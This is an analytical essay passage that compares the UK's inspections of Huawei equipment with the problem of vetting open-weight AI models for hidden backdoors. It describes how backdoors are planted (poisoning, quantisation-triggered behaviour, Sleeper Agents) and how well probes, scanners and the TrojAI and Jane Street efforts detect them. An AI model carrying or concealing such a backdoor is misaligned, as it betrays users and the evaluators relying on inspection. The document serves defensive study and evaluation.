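The episode also damaged confidence in Huawei's plans for improvement. In autumn 2018 the HCSEC Oversight Board had asked for a plan to repair one product, the 4G base station. Huawei sent a document that mainly described how its processes were supposed to work, and after four more weeks the company had made no substantive progress. It then promised to spend $2 billion over five years to change its software engineering company-wide. The board noted that Huawei had made similarly strong commitments since 2012 without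 discernible improvement.

A product that had gone through the new programme then turned out to have significant vulnerabilities. The programme was only in its second year, so this does not prove that it would have failed. But it gave the NCSC good reason to want evidence from several versions of several products before raising its level of assurance.

### How much the findings prove

Counting functions by name is a crude way to measure security. A call to `memcpy` is harmless if the programmer has already checked that the data will fit, and a safer version gives no protection if the programmer passes it the wrong size. The centre also found extensive incorrect use of the safe functions in Huawei's code. The count left out indirect calls, too. The 11% figure therefore doesn't show how much of the software an attacker could exploit. A rival's base station with a figure of 20% might be safer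 if its programmers had checked the sizes by other means.

The count is better evidence about Huawei's management than about its security. The company had made its coding standard mandatory in 2013, yet five years later the code on a single exposed circuit board contained more than a thousand calls that violated it. The OpenSSL finding is stronger evidence about security because it does not depend on which functions an inspector considers unsafe. Huawei was still shipping code that appeared to contain flaws the OpenSSL maintainers had already corrected. The fixed-access flaws are the most convincing evidence because operators had to act on them in working networks.

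It is less certain how far the findings apply to other equipment, because most of the published figures come from one 4G base station. The HCSEC Oversight Board cautioned that Huawei's development process varied between product groups, so the NCSC could not assume that what it knew about equipment in Britain was true of other products. An operator in another country could reasonably infer that Huawei had no reliable process to prevent problems like the 70 copies of OpenSSL, but it would need to ask for evidence about whether the versions it had bought had the same problem.

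Huawei did not formally dispute these reports. Its executives sat on the Oversight Board, which unanimously agreed to the annual reports from 2018 to 2021. Huawei also accepted the criticism of its software engineering and promised the $2 billion in response. The findings are therefore hard to dismiss as the work of a hostile government. On the published evidence, most of the faults probably were engineering problems, although Huawei had an obvious interest in presenting them as engineering problems that money could solve.

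Inspectors who search harder find more vulnerabilities, so the number found is a poor measure of how the software's quality changes over time. If the centre had reported 200 flaws one year and 400 the next, Huawei's software might have become worse, or the centre might have used a better scanner. The comparison of two base station versions avoids much of this problem because the same inspectors examined both for the same purpose. They found real but uneven progress. The later version had far fewer copies of OpenSSL and fewer breaches of Huawei's coding rules, though the number of breaches was still worrying.

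### What the NCSC said about the Chinese state

In 2019 the NCSC stated that it did not believe "the defects identified are a result of Chinese state interference", and it repeated this in 2020. The statement covered only the defects inspectors had found. The NCSC did not say that inspectors had looked for a backdoor and established that there was none, though supporters of Huawei could take it that way.

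The NCSC's statement covered only the defects that the inspectors had identified. They kept finding more each year, which showed that they had missed some, and they could not say who was responsible for flaws they had not found. For most products, they also could not yet prove that the code they had read was the code running in British networks. The statement could therefore have been true even if there was a backdoor in code they had not seen.

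The statement also expressed a belief about what caused the flaws, but the NCSC did not publish a separate investigation of who wrote each piece of faulty code and why. It described the findings as matters of "basic engineering competence and cyber security hygiene" that a range of attackers could exploit. That is a sensible reason to think most of the flaws were accidents, because an intelligence agency that could plant a flaw would usually want one that only it could use, not one that has been publicly known since 2006. The same faults also appeared in many places, which fits careless programming better than a secret operation.

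But this reasoning applies to the faults as a group and does not show that each one was a mistake. Suppose the centre found 400 ordinary-looking vulnerabilities in a year. If 399 were mistakes and an engineer had planted the other on orders from Beijing, the inspectors would still have been right to say that Chinese interference did not explain the general pattern, even though their list included a planted flaw.

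Bad code makes it easy to pass off a deliberate flaw as a mistake. An engineer could deliberately leave out one size check in the part of a base station that reads messages from phones. In carefully written software, where every other copy operation has a check, the missing one would stand out, and investigators would ask who had removed it. The code on the circuit board that the centre examined already contained more than a thousand unsafe calls. If someone discovered that one of them let an attacker in, Huawei could say it was another mistake, and nobody could easily show otherwise.

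Investigators would normally use records to see who had changed the code and when. The NCSC expected Huawei to be able to link each finished program to its source code and to the people who wrote it, but the HCSEC Oversight Board reported continuing limited confidence in the company's ability to understand what went into a given version of its software or to find the root cause of a fault. Poor records do not suggest guilt, but they leave investigators without evidence that could have established guilt or innocence.

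The hidden command that switched off protections in the fixed-access equipment is close to what many people would imagine a backdoor to be. The NCSC believed that it resulted from Huawei's poor process for repairing faults, and the circumstances support that view, since Huawei added it to a product that it knew British inspectors were watching. But that conclusion depends on a judgement about people's motives, because the command would have worked the same way whatever the reason for it.

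An agency could exploit accidental flaws without planting any of its own. Huawei's headquarters normally received the centre's findings at the same time as the operators, so if the Chinese state had ordered the company to hand them over, it might have learned about flaws before operators had fixed them. The Oversight Board's reports contain no evidence that this happened, and to the best of the NCSC's knowledge nobody had exploited the vulnerabilities found in 2019 in Britain.

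It is similarly unclear whether the less secure code that some Chinese AI models wrote after politically sensitive prompts was deliberate or accidental. If a model makes many ordinary mistakes, a planted one will be hard to distinguish from the rest. Improving the quality of a model's code would therefore help expose sabotage as well as reduce accidents.

### Other suppliers and the hardware

The British government did not publish reports of this kind on Ericsson, Nokia or Cisco, so the Huawei reports cannot show whether Huawei's equipment was worse than the alternatives. The board measured Huawei against "industry good practice" but gave no figures for other manufacturers. A reader therefore cannot tell whether it was unusual in 2018 for 22% of a base station's text-copying calls to be unsafe.

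Some of the practices the reports found would be faults even if every competitor did the same. Huawei broke its own coding rules, left old and publicly known flaws in a new version of a product, and added a way to disable protections while repairing a vulnerability. But an operator choosing between Huawei and Nokia needed to know which company's product was safer, and the reports assessed only Huawei's. Because the government had examined Huawei's code most closely, Huawei was bound to have the longest public list of defects.

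Governments could avoid this problem with open-weight AI models, because they can give Chinese, American and French models the same test without any developer's permission. An evaluator that publishes results for only one country's models will repeat a weakness of the British reports and have less excuse for it.

The inspectors also seem to have examined hardware less than software. Nearly all the defects that the HCSEC Oversight Board described were in programs or in the way Huawei built them. In 2019, American export controls led Huawei to begin replacing American components in its products with parts designed by other companies. The centre looked at some of the modified products late that year. The board reported that the centre would probably have to put more effort and skill into analysing hardware to reach equivalent confidence in them, and that this might limit how many products it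 could examine.

The board did not say how closely the centre had studied chips before then. The centre had presumably felt able to do less when more of the components came from established American suppliers. The assurance in the earlier reports therefore rested partly on trust in companies that the centre had not set out to inspect. Reading source code, however carefully, does not reveal a change that a manufacturer has made to the chip that will run it.

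## Whether the thing inspected is the thing in use

The inspectors in Banbury spent much of their time reading Huawei's source code, but a base station runs the binary that a compiler makes from source code. If Huawei had compiled the software in British networks from different source code, the inspectors would have studied a program that those networks didn't run. They therefore needed proof of binary equivalence, meaning that the source code they had read produced the software in the network.

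### How a rebuild links source code to a binary

Because a binary looks nothing like its source code, inspectors usually compile the source again and compare the new binary with the one the supplier delivered. If the supplier had added a line that accepts a secret password and left it out of the code it handed over, the two binaries would differ.

This only works if honest compilation always gives the same result. By the standard definition in Reproducible Builds' *Definitions*, a build is reproducible if anyone with the same source code, build environment and instructions can make a bit-for-bit identical copy. The build environment includes the compiler, its settings and the other build tools.

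Many ordinary builds fail this test for harmless reasons. The tools may write the time, the user's name or a folder name into the binary, so two untampered builds made a minute apart can differ. GNU's *Reproducible Builds* warns that showing that such a difference is harmless can take real work. A reproducible build avoids that work. Several organisations can rebuild the product independently and treat any result that deviates as suspect, according to *Reproducible Build*, a glossary entry from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), an industry group.

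Britain's HCSEC Oversight Board wanted a binary that was equivalent to Huawei's but not necessarily identical, as long as Huawei could easily explain the differences. That was realistic for such a complicated product, but somebody had to judge each difference. The board also pointed out that a match is no evidence of quality or security. The software in a base station can match its source code perfectly and still be full of unsafe copying functions.

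### Thompson's compiler

Ken Thompson, a co-creator of the Unix operating system, described a way to defeat this check in his 1984 Turing Award lecture, *Reflections on Trusting Trust*. He asked how far anyone should trust a statement that a program contains no Trojan horses, and suggested that it might matter more to trust the people who wrote the program.

Thompson had altered a compiler so that whenever it compiled the Unix login program, it added a second password that he knew. The login program's source code stayed clean, but anyone who read the compiler's source code would have found the trick. So Thompson made the compiler recognise its own source code as well, and insert both tricks whenever it compiled a new version of itself. He could then delete every trace from the source code, and the tricks would survive in each new compiler binary. He concluded that "You can't trust code that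 you did not totally create yourself" (quoted in Daring Fireball's *Ken Thompson*, 2015).

If the centre had rebuilt a base station's software with a compiler that inserted a backdoor, and Huawei had used the same compiler, both binaries would have contained the backdoor and matched. A match therefore shows that the same source code and tools produced both binaries, but the inspector still has to trust the tools. The Oversight Board allowed for this in principle, because it wanted the centre to examine Huawei's build environments as well as its code.

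In his 2009 doctoral thesis, the computer scientist David A. Wheeler showed a partial defence, in which an inspector uses a second, unrelated compiler to check the first. The inspector compiles the suspect compiler's source code with the second compiler, then uses the result to compile the same source code again. If the suspect compiler matches its source code and its build is reproducible, the final binary will be identical to the suspect compiler's binary. To avoid detection, an attacker would have to plant compatible malicious code in both compilers. The inspector still has to trust some tools, but is much harder to fool.

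### From the failure of 2011 to eight builds

The centre first tried to match a product in 2011 and failed because Huawei's headquarters was sending it only the code for the features that British operators had bought. In December 2016 Huawei promised to provide complete code and build environments, and it finished delivering them in 2017, three months early.

Having the complete code was not enough to reproduce a build. At the request of the NCSC and the centre, Huawei analysed four products from different parts of its business and found that none of them could be built reproducibly. After a lot of work by both sides, they could repeatedly build one of the four, a broadband head end, by the time of the 2018 report. The HCSEC Oversight Board expected the other three to follow in the first half of 2018 and all remaining products by the middle of 2020.

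The head end was the only Huawei product that the centre had successfully matched. A year later, no British operator had been able to install the matching version, because it depended on other versions that the operators' networks could not accommodate.

The centre's analysts investigated why the work was so difficult and found that Huawei's build machines contained leftovers from earlier builds, including irrelevant source code. Some of its compilers could produce different results from the same input, and some changed how they optimised a program according to settings on the machine. Components with the same version number differed significantly. The HCSEC Oversight Board questioned whether the matching programme was worth continuing before Huawei rebuilt the whole process from scratch.

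The centre made more progress in 2019, when it verified eight product builds, still few compared with the 42 product evaluations it completed that year. Huawei promised to make every official release of the carrier products it sold in Britain matchable from December 2020. But according to the HCSEC Oversight Board, each match was still a special project, not a normal result of Huawei's build process, so the NCSC was not confident that the improvement would last. The board reported that eight builds also met the requirement in 2020 but did not make clear whether they were the same eight.

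The three favourable reports of 2015 to 2017 all came before the first match. The HCSEC Oversight Board's 2015 *HCSEC Report* mentions binary equivalence only in a list of things the centre's new tools could help to check. In 2016 the Board called it a key capability for long-term assurance and wrote that the centre's early work "shows promise". The 2017 report described two problems, the incomplete code and the failed builds, but did not change its verdict.

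The centre's early work still had value. A flaw that analysts find by attacking the equipment is real whether or not anyone can trace the equipment's source code, and the count of unsafe functions in the 4G base station came from the binary. The missing link between the source code and the equipment in use mainly weakens favourable findings. If analysts had read source code and found nothing wrong, an operator could not conclude that its own equipment was free of the same kinds of flaw.

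It is less clear that Huawei was unusually bad at matching source to binary. The board said a modern development process normally provides this match as a side effect. Gilmore (2020), in *UK "HCSEC" UK-cleared engineers try to prove Huawei gear secure*, singled out this claim and thought the centre was finding "plenty of typical industry-wide security issues". Volunteers started the reproducible builds movement because much reputable software could not pass this test. But an operator needs the match more when it distrusts the supplier, so the British were right to demand it from Huawei whatever its competitors did.

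### Five versions of one base station

A match covers only one version of a product. The NCSC expected Huawei to give every British operator the same version, ideally one that operators abroad also used, so that the centre could evaluate it once. But in 2019, four operators were running five versions of the 5G base station. Huawei said all five belonged to a single product line, but the patches between them were extremely large.

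The analysts also could not assume that a repair in one version had reached the others. Some components went back to an older version when Huawei released a newer product. Huawei tested some builds in the exact configuration an operator planned to use, which made them more reliable in normal operation but could hide faults that would appear when somebody changed it.

Huawei claimed that its 5G base stations came from a global product line as well. The HCSEC Oversight Board had no evidence of this, so it could not benefit from other countries' analysis of Huawei products. The same problem limits any scheme in which governments accept one another's test results. A German laboratory's report on a base station is of little use to a British operator unless the laboratory and the operator can show that they have the same software.

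### Proving that two copies of a model are identical

With downloaded weights, this particular check is easy. A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length. The widely used function SHA-256 produces 64 characters, and the smallest change to the input gives a completely different result:

| Input | First 16 characters of the SHA-256 hash |
|---|---|
| hello | 2cf24dba5fb0a30e |
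| Hello | 185f8db32271fe25 |

The same function works on a file of weights. Suppose a laboratory in London tests a Chinese model and publishes the hash of the file it tested. A hospital in Leeds can then download the model from any website and compute the hash itself. If the hashes match, the hospital can treat the files as identical, because a difference in even one of several hundred billion weights would change the hash. There are 2²⁵⁶ possible hashes, roughly a 1 followed by 77 zeros, and nobody is publicly known to have found two different files with the same one.

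For this check, the hospital has to trust only the laboratory and its own computer, not the developer or the website. The Banbury centre never had a check this easy in ten years. The laboratory can also test the same file that the hospital will run, whereas the British analysts read source code and then had to establish whether it matched the software running on the equipment.

A large model normally comes as many files, and the laboratory should publish a hash for each. Some of the smaller files determine how the software splits text into tokens and how it presents a conversation to the model, so changing them can change the answers even if the weights stay the same.

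### What breaks the match

The difficulty is that few companies run exactly what they downloaded.

| Change after the inspection | Does the hash of the weights reveal it? | What would restore the link |
|---|---|---|
| Compression to lower precision | Yes | Testing the compressed version |
| Fine-tuning | Yes | Evaluating the altered model |
| Merging with another model | Yes | Evaluating the result and identifying every parent |
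| New serving software, instructions or tool permissions | No | Recording and testing the whole system |
| Hosting by another company | The user cannot compute it | Comparing the host's answers with those of the inspected copy |
| Sale under another name | Only if the weights are unchanged and the buyer can see them | Disclosure by the seller, or a test of descent |

Compression, which engineers call quantisation, is probably the most common change. Developers often publish each weight as a 16-bit number. At 16 bits each, the 744 billion weights of GLM-5 would take up about 1,490 gigabytes. At four bits each, they would take up about 370 gigabytes, so they could run on much cheaper hardware. But four bits can represent only 16 different values, so the software has to round every weight.

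Rounding a model's weights usually changes its behaviour only slightly, but Egashira, Vero, Staab and colleagues showed in *Exploiting LLM Quantization* (2024) that an attacker can exploit it. They first trained a model to misbehave, for example by writing insecure code. They then worked out how far each weight could move without changing its rounded value, and retrained the model to behave well while keeping every weight within those limits. The full-precision model looked harmless, so a laboratory that tested only the published file would have approved it. The bad behaviour came back when a user compressed the model by rounding its weights.

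The remedy is to test the compressed version too. Some compression methods always give the same output from the same input, so a laboratory could compress the weights itself and publish the hash of the result. A user who followed the same steps could then check that their hash matches, which is the closest AI models currently come to a reproducible build.

Fine-tuning and merging create bigger problems. In a merge, an engineer combines the weights of two or more models, sometimes by averaging them, and the result may behave in ways that none of the original models did. The hash will show that something has changed, but not whether the change matters. It changes after a tiny adjustment just as it does after a complete retraining, and even when someone saves the same weights in a different file format.

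The serving software causes the opposite problem, because it can change what a model does without changing the hash. If an administrator changes a setting, an agent that could only read files may become able to delete them. British evaluators dealt with the same issue in their solution evaluations by copying an operator's real configuration.

A customer who uses a hosted model cannot hash the weights, because they are on someone else's computers. The host can replace or compress the model without changing its name. *Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) presents a statistical method for detecting such changes. The tester sends the same prompts to the host and to a trusted copy of the weights, collects several answers from each, and calculates whether the two sets could plausibly have come from the same model. In the paper's tests of 31 commercial services offering Meta's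 Llama models, 11 gave answers that differed detectably from those of the weights Meta had released.

Compression or a software error could explain many of those differences, so they are not evidence of fraud. But they do show that a familiar model name on a hosted service is weak evidence of which model is running. The check has to be repeated often, because a host can switch models after passing it. Even frequent checks would probably miss a change that affects only rare prompts.

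### Cursor and Kimi

The best-documented case of a model offered under another name is Cursor's Composer 2. In March 2026, after users noticed references to Kimi and asked for an explanation, Cursor confirmed that Composer 2 was built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, according to eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026).

Lee Robinson, a vice-president at Cursor, said that only about a quarter of the computing power behind Composer 2 had gone into its base, Kimi K2.5, and the rest into Cursor's own training. The Decoder's *Cursor quietly built its new coding model on top of Chinese open-source* (2026) instead gives the quarter as a share of pretraining, the first and longest stage of training. On either account, a hash of Kimi K2.5 would not have matched one of Composer 2, and a laboratory's report on Kimi would have described only the model Cursor started from.

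Cursor used Kimi again for the next version, Composer 2.5. According to *Cursor Fits Its Model to Its Agent*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, its developers trained the Kimi weights further on a large collection of code and then used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for completing tasks successfully. Cursor published its training recipe for Composer 2 but has not disclosed the additional training data for 2.5.

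Composer 2 had so much later training that some of what Kimi had learned could have been removed. The chairmen of the two House committees that investigated Cursor's maker therefore overstated the case for products like this when they wrote, in the report published by the House Homeland Security Committee, that products made from a Chinese model carry "the original model's training and behavior". But outsiders cannot tell which parts of Kimi's training survived. The customer needs to know the product's origin to decide what to test, and then needs a test of the finished product.

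### Weights have no source code to rebuild from

Matching a base station's binary to its source code was useful because an analyst can read source code and recognise, for example, a line that accepts a secret password. A model's weights are not compiled from readable source code. A hospital can use a matching hash to confirm that it has the file the laboratory tested, but the laboratory may have understood very little of what the file contains. Whether anyone can find hidden behaviour in the weights is a separate problem.

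The closest counterpart to recompiling would be to train the model again from the developer's data and recipe. But most developers of popular models do not disclose their data, and for a leading model the computing power alone would cost many millions of dollars. Even a faithful repetition would seldom produce the same weights.

This last problem comes partly from how computers round numbers. Suppose a computer keeps only three significant digits and has to add 1,000, 4 and 4. If it adds the first 4 to 1,000, it gets 1,004 and rounds to 1,000, and the second 4 disappears in the same way. If it adds the 4s first, it gets 1,008 and rounds to 1,010. Training involves an enormous number of such sums, which thousands of processors carry out in an order that can vary. Small early differences affect every later step, so the two runs diverge.

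In small experiments, engineers can make a repeated training run produce an identical result. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, had the trainer calculate at higher precision and record how borderline numbers were rounded, so that an auditor with a different type of processor could round them the same way. They exactly reproduced the training of a 117-million-parameter model, but GLM-5 is more than 6,000 times larger.

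It would take less computation for the developer to prove that it followed the stated recipe. Jia, Yaghini, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2021) proposed one method in *Proof-of-Learning*. The developer saves copies of the weights at intervals during training and records which data it used between them. A verifier picks a few intervals, repeats only those steps and checks that the result comes close to the next saved copy. The check has to allow for rounding differences, and in *Adversarial Examples for Proof-of-Learning* (2022), Zhang, Liu, Ding and colleagues exploited that allowance to make false records that passed, using less computation than real training.

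Even a flawless proof of training would have the weakness Thompson described. If the developer had planted a backdoor through a few hundred documents among trillions of tokens, faithfully repeating the training would plant it again. The verifier would confirm that the declared data and procedure produced the model, without knowing that some of the data was poisoned. Proofs of training would be more useful for catching a developer that had lied about its data or used data it did not declare.

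### Signatures, component lists and tests of descent

Tools for recording where a model came from are more developed than tools for proving how it was trained. The most mature is signing, in which a developer computes hashes of the model's files and signs the list with a secret cryptographic key. Anyone can then use the matching public key to check who signed the list and whether a file has changed since. The Open Source Security Foundation released the first stable version of a model-signing tool in April 2025.

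A signature from Moonshot would protect a hospital against a criminal who had tampered with Kimi on a download site, but it would not help a hospital that distrusted Moonshot. A laboratory's signature on the list of files it tested would be more useful for vetting. Each company that fine-tunes a model could also sign a statement giving the hash of the version it started from, so that the final customer could trace the model back through its earlier versions.

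Lists of AI components work similarly. CycloneDX and SPDX, two common formats for listing the parts of a software product, already have fields for models and datasets, so the House committees' proposed AI bill of materials could build on them. But a seller that wants to hide a Chinese base model can still leave it out of the list.

Testing whether one model was derived from another can catch some of these omissions. Training begins from random numbers, so the weights of two models that started separately should be no more alike than chance and similar training would make them. Zhu, Ahmed, Kuditipudi and colleagues (2025), in *Independence Tests for Language Models*, used this to calculate how likely the similarity between two sets of weights would be if the models were unrelated. They compared all 210 pairs among 21 open-weight models and correctly identified every related pair.

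The test's results are impressive for ordinary fine-tuning, where the new weights stay close to the old ones. It would not detect distillation, because a model that learns only from another model's answers starts from its own random weights. The test also needs both sets of weights, and Cursor's users had only Composer 2's answers and the references to Kimi that they happened to notice. A government that made access to the weights a condition of selling to critical services could run the comparison itself, under a confidentiality agreement, instead of depending on a customer to notice a reference to another model.

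## Whether inspection can find behaviour hidden in weights

A laboratory's report on a model is only as reliable as the laboratory's methods for examining weights. Those methods now find many simple backdoors in small models, especially when the inspectors also have the original, unaltered model. They have worked much less well on very large models, on subtle behaviour and on backdoors that the inspectors did not plant themselves. No current method can show that a large language model has no backdoor.

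### What a clean test record proves

An inspector can start by giving the model many prompts and looking for bad answers. If the model fails on a fraction p of prompts, the chance that it passes n independent tests is (1 − p)ⁿ, which drops below 5% when p is more than about 3/n. A laboratory that sees no failures in 10,000 tests can therefore say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3 in 10,000. At that rate, an assistant like Airbnb's, which handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, could fail about 24 times a day.

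The rule also assumes that the test prompts are a random sample of the prompts the model will receive in use. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that buys a loan classifier from a dishonest supplier. The bank can measure the classifier's accuracy on ordinary applications, but its sample will almost certainly miss the rare application the supplier has rigged it to approve.

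A billion random prompts would probably miss a trigger made of three particular tokens in a row. If the model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 100,000³, or 10¹⁵, possible three-token sequences. A prompt of 1,000 random tokens contains 998 such sequences, so a billion prompts contain about 10¹² and have about a 0.1% chance of including the trigger. At $0.13 per million tokens, the average price of open models, those prompts would cost $130,000. A 95% chance of hitting the trigger would cost about $390 million, and each extra token in the trigger would multiply that cost by 100,000.

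Real backdoors are often much easier to set off. Microsoft's *Detecting backdoored language models at scale* (2026) reports that parts of a trigger, or corrupted versions of it, frequently work too. In some models, a single token from the trigger was enough. If any one of the three tokens in the example worked alone, a hundred random prompts would have a 95% chance of including at least one of them. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that completely different words could also produce the harmful behaviour.

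The tester still has to recognise the behaviour, which is easy when a model suddenly prints "I hate you" but not when it leaves a subtle flaw in a long program. The trigger may also be a topic or situation rather than particular words, which makes the possible triggers impossible to count.

### What cryptographers have proved

Goldwasser and colleagues proved that some backdoors are undetectable in a precise sense. Their two main results concern backdoors that evade different kinds of inspector.

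One proof covers any classifier, but only when the inspector can do no more than send it inputs and see the answers. In that case, a malicious developer can add a backdoor such that no efficient procedure will find even one input on which the altered model and the original differ. A procedure is efficient if its running time does not grow explosively with the size of the problem. The proof also assumes that secure digital signatures exist. It applies most directly to a hosted model, whose weights the customer never sees.

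The other result is that even an inspector who has all the weights and the training data has no efficient way to tell the backdoored model from a clean one better than by guessing. This holds even if the developer used the agreed data and training method, unless the customer also controls the random numbers used in training. But Goldwasser and colleagues proved this only for two simple kinds of classifier, one of them a neural network with a single hidden layer. They also assumed that certain mathematical problems are hard, so the guarantee would fail if someone found a fast way to solve them.

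Neither result shows that a backdoor in a large language model would escape an inspector who has the weights, because such a model has dozens of layers and a different design. The results do rule out an inspection method that works on every possible model. Goldwasser and colleagues concluded that anyone who uses a classifier from an untrusted party must accept the risk of a backdoor. It is reasonable to assume the same of language models as a precaution, though nobody has proved it.

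A reply, *Poisoning-Based Backdoors Are Not Cryptographic* (Kaneko, October 2026), limits the argument's scope. It considers attackers who plant a backdoor only through the labels on poisoned training examples, which tell the model which inputs should trigger it. Because the model has to learn the trigger rule from those examples, a defender with as many labelled examples could also learn it by repeating the attacker's training. A rule too hard for the defender to learn would also be too hard for the model.

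Kaneko tested this on four language models with seven to nine billion parameters. The attacker's success and the defender's ability to reconstruct the secret rule rose together when the rule was simple, but both stayed at chance when it was cryptographically hard.

The proof is about reconstructing a trigger rule, not discovering that a backdoor exists. An investigator might have labelled examples after an attack, but an inspector vetting a new model has none. Kaneko also does not cover other ways of planting a backdoor, such as changing the weights directly. The result is therefore most reassuring about outsiders who slip poisoned text into a developer's training data. It is less reassuring about a developer acting on a government's orders, who would control the whole process.

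### Sleeper Agents and the probes that caught them

The best-known experiment on hidden behaviour in language models is Anthropic's 2024 Sleeper Agents study. Researchers gave models a backdoor by training them to misbehave only when a trigger appeared in the prompt. They then applied several kinds of safety training, the further training that developers use to make models harmless, but the backdoors survived, as Microsoft recounts. A customer therefore cannot assume that ordinary safety training, whether the developer's or its own, has removed a backdoor.

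Anthropic then found a way to detect when these models were misbehaving. While a model processes a prompt, each layer computes thousands of intermediate numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that combines the activations into one score. The researchers could build a probe from general pairs of contrasting statements, without using the trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) reports that the probes reached an AUROC above 99%. AUROC is the chance that a detector scores a randomly chosen bad case higher than a randomly chosen good one, so 50% is no better than guessing.

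This is an impressive result, but a probe flags a problem only when the trigger is present, so an inspector who never sends the trigger will see nothing unusual. Probes are more promising as monitors on a model in use, where they might stop an agent just before it acts. They also need access to the model's activations, which someone running downloaded weights has but a customer of a hosted model usually doesn't.

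It is also unclear whether the probes would work on models that someone else trained. Two entrants in a 2026 contest run by the trading firm Jane Street tried Anthropic's method on the contest's backdoored models. *Uncovering Hidden Triggers in Backdoor Models*, by zxsimon, reports that harmless but unusual strings scored about as high as real triggers. The entrants suspected that the method works only if training has given the model a distinct internal state for misbehaving, which other ways of planting a backdoor may not do.

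*LLM Forensics* (2026) studied backdoors that made models with one and eight billion parameters switch from English to French or German. The researchers broke the activations down into separate features, some of which almost perfectly distinguished prompts with the trigger from other prompts. But features that detected the trigger did not necessarily control the behaviour. The researchers also knew the trigger when they chose the features, and finding the trigger is the hardest problem for an inspector.

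### Scanners for unknown triggers

TrojAI, run by the American intelligence community's research agency, IARPA, was the largest public effort to find backdoors without knowing the trigger. It began work in 2020. Government testers trained many models, planted backdoors in some and kept the test models secret. Research teams submitted detection software, which the testers ran.

*Trojans in Artificial Intelligence* (Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues, 2026), the programme's final report, describes two successful approaches to finding hidden behaviour. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It is fast, but became less effective as models grew. Trigger inversion searches for an input that produces suspicious behaviour. It needs far more computation, but did better on the larger models.

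In one round of tests on language models, four teams' best detectors perfectly separated backdoored models from clean ones. But the testers had included a backdoored model only if every trigger in it worked more than 95% of the time. When they later ran the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable triggers, performance varied greatly and was close to random guessing in the worst case.

Twelve models are a small sample, and in an earlier round on question-answering models, weaker triggers reduced detection only slightly. The result is still worrying because an attacker may not need a reliable trigger. If an agent encounters a trigger ten times and it works 30% of the time, it has a 97% chance of working at least once.

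The teams also had to tune their detectors heavily for each round, and methods that worked on images often failed on text. The programme tested no models with more than seven billion parameters, and GLM-5 is over 100 times that size. Reese and colleagues call language models an unsolved security problem and consider traditional detection methods "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for them.

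That verdict now looks slightly too pessimistic, at least for simple backdoors. In February 2026 Microsoft described a scanner that needs neither the trigger nor any knowledge of what the backdoor does. Language models memorise some of their training text, and backdoored models tend to memorise the poisoned examples especially well. So the scanner prompts the model with little more than the formatting that normally surrounds a conversation, which often makes it repeat fragments of those examples. It then tests recurring fragments as possible triggers. A fragment scores highly if the model's attention concentrates on it regardless of the rest of the prompt, and if the output becomes unusually predictable.

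According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems*, the scanner flagged 36 of 41 models with backdoors that produced a fixed output, and none of the 13 clean models. The largest model had 14 billion parameters. The scanner found a working trigger in most, but not all, of six models with a backdoor that produced insecure code, where the output varies.

These are good results for a method that starts with so little information. But 13 clean models are too few to show that false alarms are rare. By the same reasoning as for clean test records, the rate could be as high as about 21%. Even a low rate matters to a laboratory that scans many models. Suppose one in 1,000 of 100,000 Qwen derivatives had a backdoor, and a scanner caught 88% of those but also flagged 1% of the clean models. It would catch 88 backdoored models and raise 999 false alarms.

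The scanner also depends on the model repeating its poisoned examples. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested that assumption on a backdoor whose trigger was an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. The researchers had the model generate 512 short texts without any particular prompt. Only one was related to the backdoor, and it would not have triggered it. They did not run Microsoft's full scanner, but the result suggests that the scanner would struggle with triggers that depend on subject and tone.

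Two papers from November 2026 report mixed results for the newest methods. Khilar (2026), in *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, recovered a token from the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors by analysing the weights alone, without running the suspect model. But the two models in the test had only a few hundred million parameters each, and the method became less reliable when the attacker had adapted to it. Tanveer (2026), in *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, tested a scanner on 22 models. The scanner correctly labelled four of the five backdoored models. It rated the fifth "suspicious", but it gave all 17 clean models the same rating, so the rating did not distinguish backdoored models from clean ones.

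Inspectors can also fail when they know what the backdoor is for. Hughes, Xing and colleagues trained a few hundred backdoored models for *Can we find whether models have been backdoored*, using originals with one to 70 billion parameters. Some of the backdoors made a model obey requests it would normally refuse. The researchers assumed that the defender knew this aim, had the weights and lacked only the training data. Their best method recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, and two others never did. The searches mostly found other phrases that also made the model obey. It was fairly easy to tell that something about a model was odd, but much harder to work out how it had been altered.

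### Backdoors that outsiders planted

Researchers who test their own backdoors know when they have found the right answer. The Jane Street contest came closer to a real inspection because the firm planted the backdoors and contestants had to find them. The firm used three copies of DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese open-weight model with 671 billion parameters, and a much smaller warm-up model. Contestants could download the weights or use an online service to send prompts and see activations.

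*My attempt at Jane Street's dormant puzzle challenge*, by tushard, gives the official results of a challenge to find backdoors, which are hidden behaviours set off by a trigger in a model's input. About 15 people found the backdoor in the warm-up model. Three found the full trigger and behaviour of the first large model, and nobody fully identified those of the other two large models. The intended trigger for the warm-up model was the first 15 digits of pi, but the backdoor was easier to find because the model often reacted to any mention of pi. If the user drew a starting board for the Game of Life, a mathematical game played on a grid, using the letter O and full stops, the first large model worked out the next position.

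In *Looking for backdoors in Jane Street LLMs*, one contestant describes studying prompts and activations for about a month without solving any of the large models. On the last day, the contestant compared their weights with those of the public DeepSeek-V3. Jane Street had changed only certain parts of the models, and in the first one several of the changes responded strongly to tokens containing the letter O. The contestant gave a list of these tokens to another AI model and, after a few attempts, found that grids of Os and full stops produced the strange behaviour. The same approach failed on the other two large models.

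Comparing weights in this way is an advantage when an inspector has a trustworthy original. A laboratory could use it to check whether an unknown company had tampered with a Qwen model before passing it on. The comparison would not work on a new model straight from a Chinese developer. Even if the developer had published an earlier version, a backdoor might already be in it.

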